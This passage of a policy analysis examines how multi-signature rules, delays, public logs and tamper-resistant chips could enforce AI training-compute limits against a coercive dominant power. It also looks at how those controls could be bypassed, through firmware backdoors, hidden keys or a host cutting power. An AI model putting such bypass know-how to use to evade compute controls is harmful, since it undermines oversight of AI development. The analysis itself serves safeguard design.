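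Under a plain 5-of-7 rule, the United States needs four other signatures. If the six other holders are those in the model and see an 80 percent chance of punishment for refusing, five are willing to sign, so the new limit takes effect within a week of the demand. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could then complete a training run at the new limit in about three days, so the trained AI system could exist ten days after the demand.

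Now suppose the scheme has a public log and a 90-day delay, and lets holders withdraw their signatures. The request appears in the log before anyone signs. Even if four holders give in and sign by day 7, the new limit cannot take effect until day 97. The United States has then missed its deadline, but it may still get the limit if enough holders remain too afraid to withdraw their signatures.

| What happens during the delay | Chance of punishment | Extra cost of signing | Others still willing to sign | Result |
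|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 0 | 5 | Limit rises on day 97 |
| The threat becomes less believable | 50% | 0 | 3 | Limit stays |
| Voters object to giving in | 80% | 5 | 3 | Limit stays |
| Voters object, but the United States hardens its threat | 90% | 5 | 4 | Limit rises on day 97 |

The delay and log therefore protect the limit only if they weaken the threat or make giving in more damaging to the holders. In the last case, publicity makes signing harder to defend at home, but it also makes the United States less willing to back down in public.

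A 90-day delay would also work poorly with rulesets that expired every three months. The holders would have to sign each new ruleset at about the time the previous one took effect, or the previous one would expire before the new one took effect. Renewals that changed nothing would need an exemption from the delay.

### Conflicts between safeguards

A delay that gives holders time to resist could also hold up an urgent safety measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise training limits quickly, because a fixed limit becomes looser in practice as better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Exempting stricter rules from the delay would solve this problem, but a dominant power could then demand sudden restrictions on a rival's chips.

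Arbitrum lets its council skip the delay in a genuine security emergency. During the April freeze, the council briefly added a function that let it move the thief's money without the thief's permission. Many users praised the result, but several wanted clear rules on when the council could use such powers again. A dominant power could also call its demand an emergency to get the delay skipped.

Other networks have narrower emergency powers. The council of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives Ethereum accounts readable names, cannot start or amend proposals, according to ENS's *Security Council*. An emergency procedure for AI chips could similarly let key holders stop a computation but never raise a limit. But they then could not quickly fix a faulty rule that had shut down a hospital's chips.

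Combining all of these safeguards could make deadlock much more likely. A proposal that needed six signatures from rival states, a public debate and a 90-day wait might fail even if most holders wanted it. A state that expected to be stuck with bad rules might refuse to join.

### When the dominant power makes or hosts the chips

The safeguards in the chips work only if the dominant power cannot bypass them. IPTF, an Ethereum group, similarly argues that blockchain users' right to withdraw their money means little if the operator can remove that right with a software update. It cites a 2025 analysis in which 86 percent of 129 projects allowed instant updates.

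| Safeguard | If the dominant power makes the chips | If it hosts most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and delays | Fail if it has a backdoor or can replace the firmware alone | Still prevent looser rules if the chips resist tampering |
| Public log | Fails if a chip can accept unlogged rules | Works if other countries keep copies |
| Signing devices abroad | Fail if a chip accepts a hidden key | Still work |
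| Safe defaults | Fail if a chip has a hidden off switch | Fail, because the host can cut the power |
| Joint response | Works only if others discover the bypass | Still works |

Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one made by each rival bloc. If their outputs did not match, the device would lock down. The blocs could also make separate protective enclosures, one inside the other. They say this might, for example, raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. But either bloc could probably disable the device by making its own processor disagree, so this design protects better against forced loosening of restrictions than against shutdowns.

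Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 were compromised. Testing is therefore better at preventing a secret training effort that needs many chips than the theft of a model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

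No chip design can stop a host government from turning off the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard this as an advantage for enforcement, because an operator can shut down every chip in a facility from one point. It also lets the host government stop a foreign company's work on rented chips without asking any key holder. The company's own government could protect it only by ensuring that the company had enough chips elsewhere.
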